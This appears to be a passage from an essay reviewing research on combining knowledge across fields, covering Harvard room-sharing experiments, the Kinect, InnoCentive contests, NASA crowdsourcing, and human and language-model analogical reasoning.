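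Of the 6,702 pairs who shared a room, 19 (0.28 per cent) applied for a grant together, compared with 33 (0.16 per cent) of the 19,962 pairs who attended on the same night but in different rooms. Sharing a room raised the chance of a joint application by about 75 per cent, with a margin of error from 4 to 112 per cent. At the different-room rate, about 11 of the same-room pairs would have applied together anyway, so the effect comes from about eight extra pairs. Karim Lakhani, a member of the team, gave a similar warning in slides published by the Innovation Growth Lab.

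The extra applications came from people who already worked on the same kind of disease. The published percentages imply roughly these numbers:

| Pair's clinical areas | Shared a room | In different rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Same (such as both neurology) | 11 of 820 (1.3%) | 9 of 2,400 (0.4%) |
| Different | 8 of 5,900 (0.14%) | 24 of 17,600 (0.14%) |

Meeting made no difference to pairs from different clinical areas, and it did not particularly help pairs of one imaging expert and one clinician, the two groups whose knowledge the grants were meant to combine. Reviewers gave similar scores to applications whether or not the applicants had shared a room, so there is no sign that the meetings led to better proposals.

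These results seem to conflict with Catalini's, but the Harvard scientists had only about five weeks between meeting and applying, while the Paris labs took at least two years to start working together. In *Engineering serendipity*, Lane, Ganguli and colleagues (2020) followed the publications of 306 Harvard participants until 2018. All 306 had worn working electronic badges, which recorded when two wearers faced each other for at least a minute.

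On average, sharing a room had no detectable effect on how many papers a pair later wrote together. Lane and colleagues estimate that a conversation led to 1.2 more joint papers when the two people's clinical areas partly overlapped, for instance when one worked on neurology and the other on both neurology and endocrinology. But the margin of error includes zero, and only 1.9 per cent of pairs overlapped in this way. Conversations made almost no difference to pairs with no overlap, and appeared to reduce joint papers between people in the same area.

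The sizes of these estimates are not believable. People choose whom to talk to, so Lane and colleagues estimated the effect of talking from the random assignment to rooms. Sharing a room raised the chance of a conversation by only about 13 percentage points, so the calculation multiplies the effect of sharing a room, and any error in it, by almost eight. The same method predicts that two people in the same area who talked would later cite each other *minus* 2.2 times.

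The team's clearest evidence of learning comes from keywords. Among pairs who had used three to eleven of the same keywords before the event, a conversation raised the share of later keywords that one person had picked up from the other, from 4.1 to 7.7 per cent. It had no clear effect on pairs with fewer or more keywords in common. Short meetings seem to work best between people who have something to teach each other and share enough knowledge to follow it.

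### A games accessory that did a specialist's job

Scientists can also use another field's knowledge through a device that contains it, without meeting anyone from that field. In November 2010, Microsoft released the Kinect, a $150 accessory for its Xbox games console that senses how far away objects are and tracks players' movements. Within days, hobbyists had connected it to ordinary computers. Scientific American described a group at MIT that used it to browse the web with gestures. Researchers with no experience of motion sensing began using it too. Teodoridis (2021), in *Don't underestimate the role of generalists in innovation*, gives the example of Patrick Bouffard, who mounted a Kinect on a drone so that the drone could avoid obstacles.

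*Understanding Team Knowledge Production* (2018), by the innovation researcher Florenta Teodoridis, treats the Kinect hack as a natural experiment because it suddenly made motion sensing cheap and researchers had not planned for it. Teodoridis found that teams then had less need for motion-sensing specialists. Specialists from other areas joined this research by working with generalists, people whose knowledge covers several areas. For example, a physiotherapist who wanted to measure how patients walk might once have needed an expert in motion sensing. With a Kinect, a colleague who knew some computing and some medicine might be enough.

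This is direct evidence on the second premise of the argument for general AI, that joining distant knowledge requires one system competent in both fields. The Kinect contained no knowledge of medicine or drones, and its users didn't need to know how to build a depth sensor, so a narrow tool replaced expertise in a second field. But the teams still needed someone with enough breadth to see what the tool was good for and connect it with another specialist's problem.

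Nagle and Teodoridis (2020), in *Jack of all trades and master of knowledge*, looked at that role more closely by matching researchers of similar ability whose earlier work differed in breadth and comparing how they responded to the Kinect. The broader researchers were better at recognising and using the new knowledge. So a specialist tool can reduce the breadth a team needs without eliminating that need. A general-purpose AI model might be able to meet the remaining need, but so might a person or a good search engine.

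The Kinect also made equipment cheaper, which complicates the result. Some teams may have included motion-sensing specialists for their expensive equipment, and dropped them once anyone could buy a sensor. In that case, the Kinect replaced the specialists' equipment as well as their expertise. It was also unusually easy to reuse, because a measurement of distance means the same thing in every field. A doctor's judgement about which symptoms matter would be much harder to build into a device.

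### Mathematics after the Soviet collapse

Soviet mathematicians had worked for decades in partial isolation from the West and were especially strong in some subfields. When the Soviet Union collapsed, a large body of their work suddenly became available to Western mathematicians. The subfields where the Soviets had been strong began to change quickly, while others changed little. Teodoridis, Michaël Bikard and Keyvan Vakili used this difference in *Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier* (2019) to compare specialists with generalists.

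The researchers expected generalists to do better in slow-moving fields because, as Roberto (2018) explains in *Generalists vs. Specialists*, specialists there may run short of new ideas and inspiration from other areas is more useful. They expected specialists to do better in fast-moving fields because only specialists could keep up with the new work and use it. The results supported both predictions. Specialists also became more sought after as collaborators in fast-moving fields, and generalists in slow-moving ones.

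An earlier study of the same event, by Ajay Agrawal, Avi Goldfarb and Teodoridis, found that in the subfields that received the most Soviet work, teams grew and mathematicians became more specialised. Together, the two studies suggest that people cope with fast-growing knowledge by specialising and working in teams.

This doesn't necessarily apply to AI. Human generalists fall behind in a fast-moving field partly because they have limited time to read, whereas a model can absorb the new papers in every subfield. The generalists in these studies also worked across areas of theoretical mathematics, which are much closer to each other than fields such as mathematics and medicine.

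### Who scores an unusual proposal

A team that has combined two fields still has to persuade someone to fund its work. Kevin Boudreau, Eva Guinan and colleagues studied this in a medical grant competition, first in *The Novelty Paradox* and then in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016). They randomly assigned 15 proposals to each of 142 expert evaluators, which produced 2,130 scores. They measured a proposal's novelty by how many of its keyword pairs had not appeared together in earlier medical papers.

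The evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own expertise. The lottery makes the second result more convincing because experts from near and far scored the same proposals, so proposal quality cannot explain why the nearer experts were harsher. Novelty was not randomly assigned, so highly novel proposals may have scored badly because they were worse, although the researchers argue that experts find new ideas hard to judge. Teplitskiy and colleagues found no penalty for novelty in journals' peer reviews.

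### A language model in place of a colleague

In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested whether AI can stand in for a colleague with different expertise. They asked 776 professionals at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble to develop new product ideas, and randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without a general-purpose language model. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side.

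People who worked alone with the model produced ideas of about the same quality as pairs who worked without it. Without AI, the research staff tended to propose technical solutions and the commercial staff commercial ones. With AI, both groups proposed a more balanced mix. This supports the view that one broad model can supply knowledge that would otherwise come from a second person. But the experiment included no specialist AI tools, so it did not test whether a model trained only on marketing would have helped the research staff just as much. The two groups also worked for the same company on the same kinds of products, and evaluators judged their proposals before anyone had tried to make or sell them.

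### From one campus to all of science

The Harvard scientists all worked for the same university and its hospitals, and all wanted a grant for imaging research. Boudreau, Brady and colleagues call this a best case for finding a partner. Chance meetings might therefore achieve less elsewhere, or they might achieve more because strangers at different institutions have more to learn about each other.

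Scientists also have limited time to collaborate. During the Paris moves, labs worked more with their new neighbours, but their work with labs elsewhere on campus fell by more than this gain, and they spent a larger share of their effort on their own projects. A policy of introducing every scientist to people in other fields might therefore mostly replace existing collaborations with new ones.

These experiments are also far too small to measure breakthroughs. Catalini's estimates imply about 0.02 extra joint papers a year for each pair of new neighbours, or about eight a year if all 383 pairs had stayed together. If one paper in a thousand were a breakthrough, it would take more than a century, on average, to produce an extra one.

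## Outsiders who solve problems in open contests

The experiments in Paris and at Harvard tested whether scientists put near each other would find something to work on. In an open contest, an organisation publishes a problem it has failed to solve, and people from any field decide for themselves whether they can help. Researchers call this broadcast search. In 1714, for example, the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a reliable way to find longitude at sea. Isaac Newton, the judges' chief scientific adviser, was sure the answer had to come from astronomy, but John Harrison, a carpenter and clockmaker, solved the problem with a better clock.

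Most of the modern evidence comes from InnoCentive, a website that grew out of the drug company Eli Lilly in 2001. In its early contests, entrants were somewhat more likely to win if they thought the problem was further from their field. This association is weak, and a later study did not find it. The contests provide better evidence that specialists can help a distant field if someone first describes its problem in terms they understand.

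### How the contests work

Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009), in *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, describe how firms post problems on InnoCentive. A firm's scientists and InnoCentive's staff write two or three pages, which people outside the field can follow, explaining the problem, the criteria for success, the deadline and the prize. Every week InnoCentive emails its new challenges to all registered users, who numbered more than 80,000 by the end of the study period. Anyone may register, but users see only a summary of a challenge until they accept terms on confidentiality and patent rights.

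Entrants do not know who else is competing. Some problems need only a written proposal, while others require laboratory evidence or a sample. InnoCentive's staff check that entries meet the requirements and pass them to the firm, whose scientists judge them without knowing who the entrants are. The firm can award one prize, several or none, and winners transfer their rights in the solution.

*The Value of Openness in Scientific Problem Solving* (Lakhani, Jeppesen and colleagues, 2007) examined 166 problems that 26 firms posted on InnoCentive between June 2001 and January 2005. Most of the firms had already tried to solve them, some for several years. Outsiders solved 49 (29.5 per cent), including 5 of 7 problems in biology, 22 of 71 in chemical synthesis and none of 11 in biochemistry. On average, about 240 people read the full statement of a problem and 10 entered. Two of the four researchers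 worked for InnoCentive. The study had no comparable figure for what the firms might have achieved by spending more time or hiring consultants.

In one contest, a firm wanted to know whether an abnormality in a drug study was a sign of toxicity. Leading toxicologists inside and outside the firm could not explain it. A scientist with a doctorate in protein crystallography, the study of protein structures using crystals, solved the problem within weeks using methods common in her field. In another contest, four people won prizes for different ways of delivering an ingredient in a food-grade polymer. The winners were an aerospace physicist, the owner of a small agricultural business, a specialist in delivering drugs through the skin, and an industrial scientist.

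### What the winners had in common

Jeppesen and Lakhani's survey received usable answers from 320 of the 993 people who had entered at least one contest, including 39 of the 59 winners. Respondents rated how far the problem was from their expertise on a scale where 1 meant inside their field, 4 at its boundary and 7 outside it. Those who rated the problem as further from their expertise were more likely to have won.

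Jeppesen and Lakhani also expected women to do well, because scientific institutions had often kept them at the margins, where they might have developed different approaches. Women who opened a problem were less likely than men to enter, but those who entered won more often:

| Group | Women who won | Men who won |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who entered | 9 of 113 (8%) | 50 of 880 (6%) |
| People in the survey | 7 of 32 (22%) | 32 of 288 (11%) |

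The gap among all entrants could easily be due to chance. Jeppesen and Lakhani give much larger figures, from a statistical model that allows for people's decisions about whether to enter. In this model, each step away from a solver's own field raised the chance of winning by 3.3 percentage points, and being a woman raised it by 23.4 points. But the model's coefficients also imply that a typical survey respondent had a better than even chance of winning, when only 12 per cent of respondents won. The effects may be real, but they are probably much smaller. Jeppesen and Lakhani suggest that women may have entered only when they were confident of their solution, in which case their success would not come from thinking differently.

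According to Lakhani and colleagues, 72.5 per cent of winners based their entry at least partly on an existing solution, either their own or someone else's. They usually had to change it substantially, and only 5 per cent had a solution of their own that they could submit unmodified. About nine in ten entrants worked alone, and most did not consult anyone. So one person usually combined the two fields, but needed to know only one of them well, because the problem statement contained what was necessary from the other.

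Winners also tended to be specialists. Entrants who chose fewer scientific interests from a list when they registered were more likely to win. Lakhani and colleagues also found that firms were more likely to get a solution when entrants had few interests each but varied interests as a group. This is almost the opposite of the premise that combining distant knowledge requires one system competent in both fields, although a list of interests is only a rough guide to what someone knows.

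### Distance, selection and luck

A contest can succeed just because many people enter. If every entry had an independent 5 per cent chance of success, 7 entries would solve a problem 30 per cent of the time, and 17 entries would solve it 58 per cent of the time. On InnoCentive, unsolved problems attracted 7 entries on average, and solved ones about 17. Lakhani and colleagues found that the number of entries no longer mattered once they accounted for the entrants' interests, but it did matter in simpler versions of their analysis. A contest with more entrants will also cover more interests, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

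Luck of this kind would not explain why distant entrants beat near ones, but the evidence that they did is weak. The simple correlation between distance and winning was 0.09, too small to rule out chance in a sample of this size. When Jeppesen and Lakhani left out people who had worked in teams, the association in their main model was no longer statistically significant.

The ratings of distance are also subjective, and entrants gave them after the contest, when winners may have liked to think they had solved a problem from outside their own field. InnoCentive's records provide a check that does not depend on memory, because they show whether a solver had registered an interest in the problem's discipline. Entrants who had not were no more likely to win than those who had. This is not decisive, since people can be interested in subjects they know little about.

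Few entrants were far outside their own field, either. The average distance was 2.9, closer to the middle of a solver's field than to the outside, so the study mostly compares people well inside their field with people near its edge. Jeppesen and Lakhani warn that success might fall again at greater distances, which they could not observe because people who felt a problem was too far from their field never entered.

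Selection probably made distant entrants look better in two ways. The firms' own experts had usually tried the standard methods already, which left less for other insiders to contribute. And a toxicologist might enter a toxicology contest with a fairly ordinary idea, while a crystallographer would probably enter only after spotting a specific connection. So the result does not mean that a randomly chosen crystallographer would do better than a randomly chosen toxicologist. To test that, researchers would have to assign people to problems, as some have done in experiments with people from analogous markets. The same selection problem affects the finding that authors who publish far from their own field write more hit papers.

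Acar and van den Ende (2016), in *Knowledge Distance, Cognitive Search, and Creativity*, asked the same question about distance in a later survey of InnoCentive solvers. Among 230 people whose contests had produced a winner, distance alone had no detectable effect. Each step on the scale multiplied the odds of winning by 0.99, with a margin of error from 0.76 to 1.29. That range includes a modest advantage for outsiders, so the two studies do not strictly contradict each other.

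Acar and van den Ende did find that distance mattered in combination with how people worked. Among those who spent many hours on a problem, outsiders did best if they drew on few areas of knowledge, and insiders did best if they drew on many. This may be because an outsider brings an unusual idea and needs time to fit it to the problem, while an insider has to look for one. But the pattern is an interaction among three self-reported measures in a small sample, and it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. Evidence from beyond science contests is also mixed. *Inspiration Source Distance and Design Ideation* (2014) found that on a platform for design problems, conceptually closer sources of inspiration seemed more useful than distant ones.

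### Describing a problem to people outside the field

Outsiders can only help if they understand the problem. Pollok, Lüttgens and Piller (2019), in *Attracting solutions in crowdsourcing contests*, studied 637 projects and measured how far each problem was from what the organisation posting it already knew. Problems at a moderate distance attracted the most attention from solvers. The researchers argue that distance affects how well an organisation can describe a problem. High-status organisations that gave their names benefited at any distance, perhaps because solvers trusted them despite an unclear description. The study measured interest in the contests, so it doesn't show which problems got the best solutions.

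In 2013, Karim Lakhani, Eva Guinan and colleagues described a particularly successful example of translating a problem for outsiders. Immunologists needed a better way to work out which gene segments the body had joined to make each of its immune receptors, the molecules that recognise infections. The team restated the task without the biology, as a problem about comparing strings of letters, and posted it for two weeks on TopCoder, a site for competitive programmers. None of the 122 people who submitted code was a computational biologist, but the best program was more accurate than a standard tool from the US National Institutes of Health and about 1,000 times as fast.

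The programmers did not have to learn immunology because the organisers had already recognised that the immunological problem was one about strings. The organisers had also chosen which kind of specialist to ask before the contest opened. The toxicology problem is a better example of a contest finding an unsuspected link, because the firm that had the problem had no idea that the answer would come from crystallography.

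An open contest needs a good description of the problem, and it also needs the people who posted the problem to consider the answers. Lifshitz-Assaf (2018), in *Dismantling Knowledge Boundaries at NASA*, spent three years following scientists and engineers in the agency's space life sciences division, which began posting important research problems online in 2009. The staff wrote the problems, judged the entries and decided whether to use them. According to *From problem solvers to solution seekers*, a talk about the study, more than 3,000 people worked on 14 problems and solved four within three months.

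Some staff then changed how they worked, while others rejected the approach or only appeared to adopt it. Lifshitz-Assaf traces the difference to how staff saw their profession. People who took pride in solving problems themselves felt threatened by the contests and did not use the outside solutions. Those who came to see their job as finding solutions from any source did use them. A summary by the Academy of Management (2022) describes this as a shift from "the lab is my world" to "the world is my lab". This detailed study of one organisation shows that a working solution from outside can go unused, but it cannot show how common such resistance is.

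### Splitting a robotic arm into separate contests

Large engineering problems are harder to broadcast, because a design for one part has to fit all the others. A team at George Washington University worked with NASA to study how dividing a problem affects who can solve it. Their test case was a robotic arm for Astrobee, a robot that flies inside the International Space Station. *Linking solver characteristics, solving processes and solution attributes* (Szajnfarber, Hennig and colleagues, 2023) describes 17 contests based on five versions of the task. One version left the arm whole. The others split it into two, four or eight parts, sometimes by function, such as the gripper, and sometimes by discipline, such as software.

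The brief for one part, *NASA Contest*, offered $500 for designing the software that controls the arm. The software had to turn requests from Astrobee into commands for the arm's electronics. NASA promised to supply the position, range of motion and control modes of every motor, and details of what the sensors could measure. A programmer could therefore design the software without designing an arm. For this to work, NASA's engineers had to decide in advance what information would pass between the parts.

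More than 16,000 people registered, but only 147 submitted entries, for a total of 263. Dividing the task did not attract more entries to each contest: the whole arm received 27, while the eight-part version received about 17 per part. The researchers rated 61 per cent of the judged entries for the whole arm as fully detailed, compared with a slightly higher 70 per cent for the eight-part version. These ratings measured how complete the designs were, not how well they would work, and the eight parts would also have to work together to make a good arm.

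Szajnfarber, Topcu and Lifshitz-Assaf (2022), in *Towards a solver-aware systems architecting framework*, used a simulation to explore which parts of a problem should go to experts, specialists or crowds of amateurs. They found that the best way to divide a problem depends on who will work on it. The best combinations of division and solver improved performance, cut costs and left less work for experts, but some divided the problem in ways engineers would not normally choose. These results come from an abstract model, so they show that such combinations are possible, but not that real projects would benefit as much.

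### Lessons for a coordinator of specialists

InnoCentive's staff coordinated specialists without needing to know in advance which fields were connected. This partly answers the question of how anyone would know which specialist AI systems to link. A coordinator could send each problem to every system and have each assess whether it can help, instead of examining every pair of fields.

This takes a lot of time when the specialists are human. Entrants reported spending about 40 hours on each solution. If that was typical of all entries, entrants spent roughly 1,300 hours for every problem solved, not counting the time of people who only read the problem statement. AI systems could probably read and attempt problems for much less money, but the firm would still have to check their answers, sometimes with laboratory tests.

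Human specialists are also much broader than most specialist models. The crystallographer could read about an unfamiliar problem, recognise that her methods applied and explain her answer to toxicologists. AlphaFold can predict a protein's structure, but it cannot read a description of a toxicology problem and decide whether protein structures are relevant. In a network of such models, a person or a general-purpose language model would have to do this as coordinator. The coordinator would need to know roughly what each model can do, though not how to do it. The InnoCentive results suggest that deep knowledge of both fields is unnecessary, but they don't show that a system can work without any broad component.

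The contests are also limited to problems that someone has already noticed and can state clearly, with a test for whether an answer works. Jeppesen and Lakhani suggest that some problems may have gone unsolved because the firms had separated them badly from a larger problem or had thought about them in the wrong way. A coordinator that only passes on questions would repeat those mistakes unless the specialists could also question how the problem was posed.

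## Laboratory and workplace studies of far analogy

The crystallographer who explained a puzzling drug study on InnoCentive had to notice that methods from her field applied to it. Psychologists study this kind of noticing in experiments on analogy, the use of one thing to solve or explain another by comparison. In a far analogy, the two things share a structure of relations but otherwise look quite different. Experiments since 1980 have found that people often fail to connect two things they already know, so a person who knows two fields may never connect them. The experiments also found that most people succeed once someone tells them to try.

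### Retrieving, mapping and checking

In *Structure-Mapping*, Gentner (1983) explained analogies by separating attributes from relations. An attribute describes one object, as in "the sun is yellow". A relation connects two or more objects, as in "the planet revolves around the sun". A higher-order relation connects other relations, as in "the planet revolves around the sun because the sun attracts it".

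Gentner's main example is the comparison between an atom and the solar system, usually credited to the physicist Ernest Rutherford. The nucleus corresponds to the sun and the electrons to the planets. People who understand the analogy ignore the sun's attributes, so they don't conclude that the nucleus is yellow. They also carry over only some relations, such as the sun being more massive than a planet, but not the sun being hotter.

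Gentner's explanation is that people prefer relations that belong to a connected system. Mass, attraction, distance and orbit depend on one another in similar ways in both cases. The strength of the attraction, F, is:

Solar system: F = G × m₁m₂ / R²

Atom: F = k × q₁q₂ / R²

R is the distance between the two objects, m stands for their masses, q for their electric charges, and G and k are constants. In both systems the objects pull on each other with equal force, which accelerates the lighter one more, so it revolves around the heavier one. Temperature appears in neither equation, so people ignore it.

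A comparison between two star systems is near because they share attributes as well as relations. Comparing a sunflower to the sun explains nothing because they share only their appearance. Gentner treats the difference between near and far analogies as a matter of degree.

In the encyclopedia entry *Analogy*, Gentner (2025) also distinguishes three steps in using an analogy: retrieving a source from memory, mapping its relations onto the new problem, and checking whether the resulting inferences are true. The analogy between the atom and the solar system shows why checking is needed, because the physics of Rutherford's time implied that an orbiting electron would lose energy and spiral into the nucleus. Structure mapping mainly describes the second step and doesn't explain why someone studying atoms would think of planets.

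### The radiation problem

In *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980), Gick and Holyoak tested these steps with a problem from the psychologist Karl Duncker. A doctor has to destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through, while weaker rays harm neither. One solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they combine only there.

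Some students first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but a large force would set off the mines on them, so the general splits the army into small groups that take different roads and arrive together. Other students read a less similar story, in which a general divides his troops in the same way for a parade.

The table combines two experiments. In the first, students could reread their story while working on the medical problem. In the second, before seeing the problem, students memorised the fortress story and two irrelevant ones, supposedly to test their recall. The hint was only that a story might help, with no explanation of how.

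| What students had | Found the solution |
|---|---|
| No story | 8% of 50 |
| Parade story and a hint | 49% of 45 |
| Fortress story and a hint | 76% of 47 |
| Three memorised stories, no hint | 20% of 15 |
| Three memorised stories and a hint | 92% of 12 |

Differences in recall don't explain the gap between the last two rows, since students without a hint recalled about 34 of the fortress story's 43 points and those with a hint recalled about 32. Twelve of the 15 students without a hint said it had not occurred to them to use the stories. Two of the three who found the solution gave only a partial version and said they had not considered the stories either, so perhaps one student in 15 noticed the analogy.

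These groups were very small, but other experiments gave similar results. Pedone and colleagues (2001) report that in Gick and Holyoak's work, typically about 10 per cent of people solved the problem without a story and 30 per cent with one, and that a hint added roughly another 50 percentage points. Bauernschmidt later replicated the benefit of the hint in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*.

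Students might miss the connection because they memorize the story before they know what it could be used for. To test this, Gick and Holyoak had 20 students work on the medical problem for ten minutes, read and recall the fortress story, and then return to the problem. Two students found the solution before reading the story, seven found it afterward without being told to use the story, and six more found it only when told to. Christensen and Schunn (2005) had more encouraging results with other puzzles. People who came across a relevant clue after getting stuck sometimes used it unprompted, and they solved more problems than they usually did after an irrelevant task.

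Mapping and checking can also go wrong. Gick and Holyoak asked 45 students to work out for themselves how the general could take the fortress, and 22 thought of sending small groups down different roads. Only nine of the 22 then applied the idea to the rays, although the instructions said the first problem might help. Another 24 suggestions involved sending small groups one after another down the same road. Ten of the students who suggested this went on to propose spreading the radiation over time, which would not spare the healthy tissue. Students given a good analogy also proposed some other solutions less often. In the experiment where students could reread the stories, 28 per cent of those without a story suggested protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive, compared with 2 per cent of those who had read about the fortress.

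A student who remembers the story and understands the problem has all the knowledge needed to connect them, but usually fails to. This counts against the idea that broad knowledge is enough for a system to make distant connections, but not against the idea that it is necessary, because the hint came from experimenters who had already seen the connection. A hint also works well when there are only three stories to try, but Gick and Holyoak point out that people could hardly test everything they know this way.

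### Analogies in working laboratories

Undergraduates solving puzzles may be a poor guide to scientists who have spent years on a subject. For *How scientists think*, Dunbar (1997) spent a year with four leading molecular biology laboratories at a US university and recorded their weekly meetings, where members present results and argue about what they mean. The scientists made 99 analogies in 16 of these meetings. In 40 of the analogies, they compared things within one organism, such as HIV in the body and a version of it in the laboratory, and in 57 they compared different organisms. Only two analogies came from outside biology, and in both the speaker was explaining something. One compared a chance result from PCR, a method of copying DNA, to a monkey typing Shakespeare.

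Scientists used 23 of the 99 analogies to form hypotheses and 31 to design or repair experiments, and most of these were near analogies. For example, a team studying a gene of unknown function in the malaria parasite might find that clams have a similar gene with a known function, and guess that the malaria gene does the same job. The team could also copy the methods used to study the clam gene.

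In 31 of the 57 comparisons between organisms, the scientists had found matches such as the clam gene by searching a computer database for genes with similar sequences. They did not have to remember these genes, because software did the retrieval that Gick and Holyoak's students found so hard. The software could do this without understanding biology because genes with similar sequences often have similar functions. Few other fields have a surface similarity that is such a convenient guide to deeper similarity. Colleagues helped check the conclusions, and at one meeting of the HIV laboratory they limited, extended, replaced or rejected 7 of the presenter's 11.

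Dunbar's categories affect the result because they count any comparison between two organisms as biological, and therefore as fairly near, even though a zoologist might regard a clam and a malaria parasite as extremely far apart. The study shows that these successful laboratories rarely drew analogies from outside biology during meetings, but it cannot rule out far analogies that occurred to someone at other times.

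Saner and Schunn (1999), in *Analogies Out of the Blue*, looked for the same pattern in psychology, using recordings of five laboratory meetings and three formal talks in one department. About 80 per cent of the 67 analogies across the two settings stayed within psychology. Speakers used 71 per cent of the more distant analogies in formal talks to support their reasoning, but none of those in laboratory meetings. The percentages imply five out of seven against none out of seven, so the contrast is large but rests on very few cases.

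Saner and Schunn suggest that scientists often add far analogies after a discovery to explain it or persuade others. Dunbar suspects the same of some famous examples, and notes that historians have questioned whether the solar system had any role in Rutherford's discovery. The scientists Dunbar interviewed after meetings rarely remembered the analogies they had just used, so their recollections years later would be poor evidence. However, the formal talks and the laboratory meetings concerned different projects, so nobody followed one idea from its origin to its public presentation.

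### The analogical paradox

Dunbar described what he called the "analogical paradox": participants in laboratory experiments mostly retrieve sources that resemble a problem on the surface, while people outside them seem to use deeper similarities with ease. Dunbar and Blanchette report in *The in vivo/in vitro approach to cognition* that the scientists at the laboratory meetings frequently drew on structural similarities. This is compatible with the lack of analogies from outside biology, because an analogy between closely related subjects can still depend on structure.

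Perhaps laboratory subjects do badly because experimenters choose the source for them. In *How analogies are generated* (Blanchette and Dunbar, 2000), participants made up their own analogies for or against cutting a government's budget deficit to zero, and often chose sources with little surface resemblance to public finances. Surface resemblance mattered much more when participants had to retrieve stories that the experimenters had supplied.

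Trench and Minervino (2014), in *The Role of Surface Similarity in Analogical Retrieval*, objected that people asked for an analogy may invent one instead of remembering it, and may know more distant cases than close ones. Suppose someone knows 5 close cases and 100 distant ones, and recalls 40 per cent of the close cases but only 5 per cent of the distant ones. That person will produce two close analogies and five distant ones, even though each close case was eight times as likely to come to mind. Trench and Minervino adapted the method to deal with both problems and found that surface similarity still mattered.

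Researchers still disagree about whether surface or structural similarity has more influence on retrieval. *Accessing Distant Analogs Over Superficial Matches*, by Trench, Tavernini and colleagues, describes the objection that surface matches in earlier experiments had an unfair advantage because they accidentally shared some structure too. Minervino and Trench's *Surface matches prevail over distant analogs during retrieval* (2024) combined people's own memories with tighter experimental control and again found an advantage for surface matches. But *Analogical Retrieval*, a page on World Wide, a listing of academic talks, describes experiments in which structural similarity was the main influence.

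Far analogies may be more useful in engineering than in molecular biology, perhaps because the same mechanism can work in many different products. Christensen and Schunn (2007), in *The relationship of analogical distance to analogical function and preinventive structure*, recorded engineers at work and found roughly equal numbers of analogies from within and outside their own area of design. The engineers used both kinds to solve problems, but relied mostly on distant ones for explanations. They made fewer distant analogies when they had a prototype in front of them. It is still uncertain how often people retrieve distant sources, so tools such as the analogy search engine in *Accelerating Innovation Through Analogy Mining* (2017) might help them.

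### Whether distant sources produce better ideas

The difficulty of retrieving distant sources would matter less if they were no better than near ones. Researchers have tested whether they are better by giving people sources at different distances. In some experiments, far sources led to more novel or better ideas, while in others near and far sources worked equally well.

In *The Meaning of "Near" and "Far"*, Fu, Chan and colleagues (2013) offered a way to reconcile conflicting findings about far analogy. They gave engineering students a design problem along with patents as inspiration, and measured each patent's distance from the problem by comparing their texts. Far patents did worse than near ones, the opposite of what members of the same team had found in 2011. When the researchers placed the patents from both studies on one map, the earlier study's "far" patents were nearer to the problem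 than the new study's "far" patents. They concluded that a source can be too distant, and that a middle distance may be best.

This explanation is plausible, but the researchers reached it by comparing two separate experiments, which may have differed in other ways. A better test would randomly assign people within one experiment to sources at many distances. The result implies that studies can reach opposite conclusions just because they use "near" and "far" for different ranges of distance.

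Joel Chan, Steven Dow and Christian Schunn (2015) studied the sources of hundreds of ideas from 12 design challenges on OpenIDEO, a website where people design responses to social problems and link to whatever inspired them. They used a computer program to estimate how far each source was from the problem by comparing the topics in their texts, and they counted an idea as successful if an expert panel shortlisted it. Ideas that cited sources were more likely to be shortlisted, and among these, ideas with nearer sources did better. People chose their own sources, so weaker designers might have chosen more distant ones. The experts may also have preferred ideas they could easily imagine putting into practice.

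Nikolaus Franke, Marion Poetz and Martin Schreier (2014) varied the people instead of the sources. They recruited hundreds of carpenters, roofers and inline skaters, three groups who often don't wear their safety gear because it is uncomfortable. Each group suggested improvements to carpenters' breathing masks, roofers' safety belts and skaters' pads. Each was therefore an insider for one product and an outsider for the other two, so a difference between insiders and outsiders could not arise just because, say, roofers are more inventive than skaters.

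Outsiders' ideas were more novel but less ready for immediate use. Using outsiders raised novelty almost two-thirds as much as replacing average users with "lead users", whose needs are ahead of the rest of the market. The gain was larger when the two markets were further apart, and especially strong among the most novel ideas. This is better evidence for the value of outsiders than the InnoCentive surveys, because people in those surveys chose which problems to attempt.

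A breakthrough requires more than novelty, though, and an impractical idea may be novel because earlier designers had good reasons to avoid it. The participants in this experiment also didn't have to find the analogy between the markets, because the researchers had already recognised that skaters and roofers have similar reasons for leaving their safety gear at home.

### Analogies in language models

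Like the students who had memorised the fortress story, a language model trained on text from many fields may have all the relevant knowledge and still fail to retrieve it, map it onto a new problem or check the result.

Early tests focused on mapping. Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 number puzzles, letter puzzles, word pairs and stories, and found that it matched or beat university students on most of them. They also gave it the radiation problem. GPT-3 solved it when given only the fortress story, but when they added two irrelevant stories, it failed until they told it to use the stories, much as many of Gick and Holyoak's students had. However, the problem appears in many psychology books, so the answer may well have been in GPT-3's training data.

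Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell (2024) tried to separate reasoning from familiarity by changing the alphabet. If "abcd" becomes "abce", then "ijkl" should become "ijkm", because the last letter moves one place forward. In a shuffled alphabet, the letter after "l" might be "t", so the answer would be "ijkt". People still did well after such changes, but the scores of GPT-3 and GPT-4 fell sharply. Webb and colleagues replied that the altered puzzles also require counting through an unfamiliar list, and in a 2025 journal article they showed that GPT-4 could solve them when it could write and run code. GPT-4 may therefore have had more trouble keeping track of positions than seeing the relation.

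Tests with stories come closer to the problem of finding a distant source. In 2024, Zhivar Sourati and colleagues asked models to choose which of two stories was analogous to a third. GPT-4 was good at recognising near analogies, but without worked examples it did worse than chance on far ones. It seems to have chosen stories that were similar on the surface, as people tend to do.

In a 2025 study, Phanish Puranam, Prothit Sen and Maciej Workiewicz separated retrieval from checking by asking people and GPT-4 to match business problems with earlier cases that might help solve them. GPT-4 found the plausible matches but also accepted many that resembled the problem only superficially. People found fewer matches, but a larger share of those they chose were sound. Taewhoo Lee and colleagues, also in 2025, examined the internal activity of language models and found that they sometimes represented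 the right relation but failed at mapping, or applying it to new objects.

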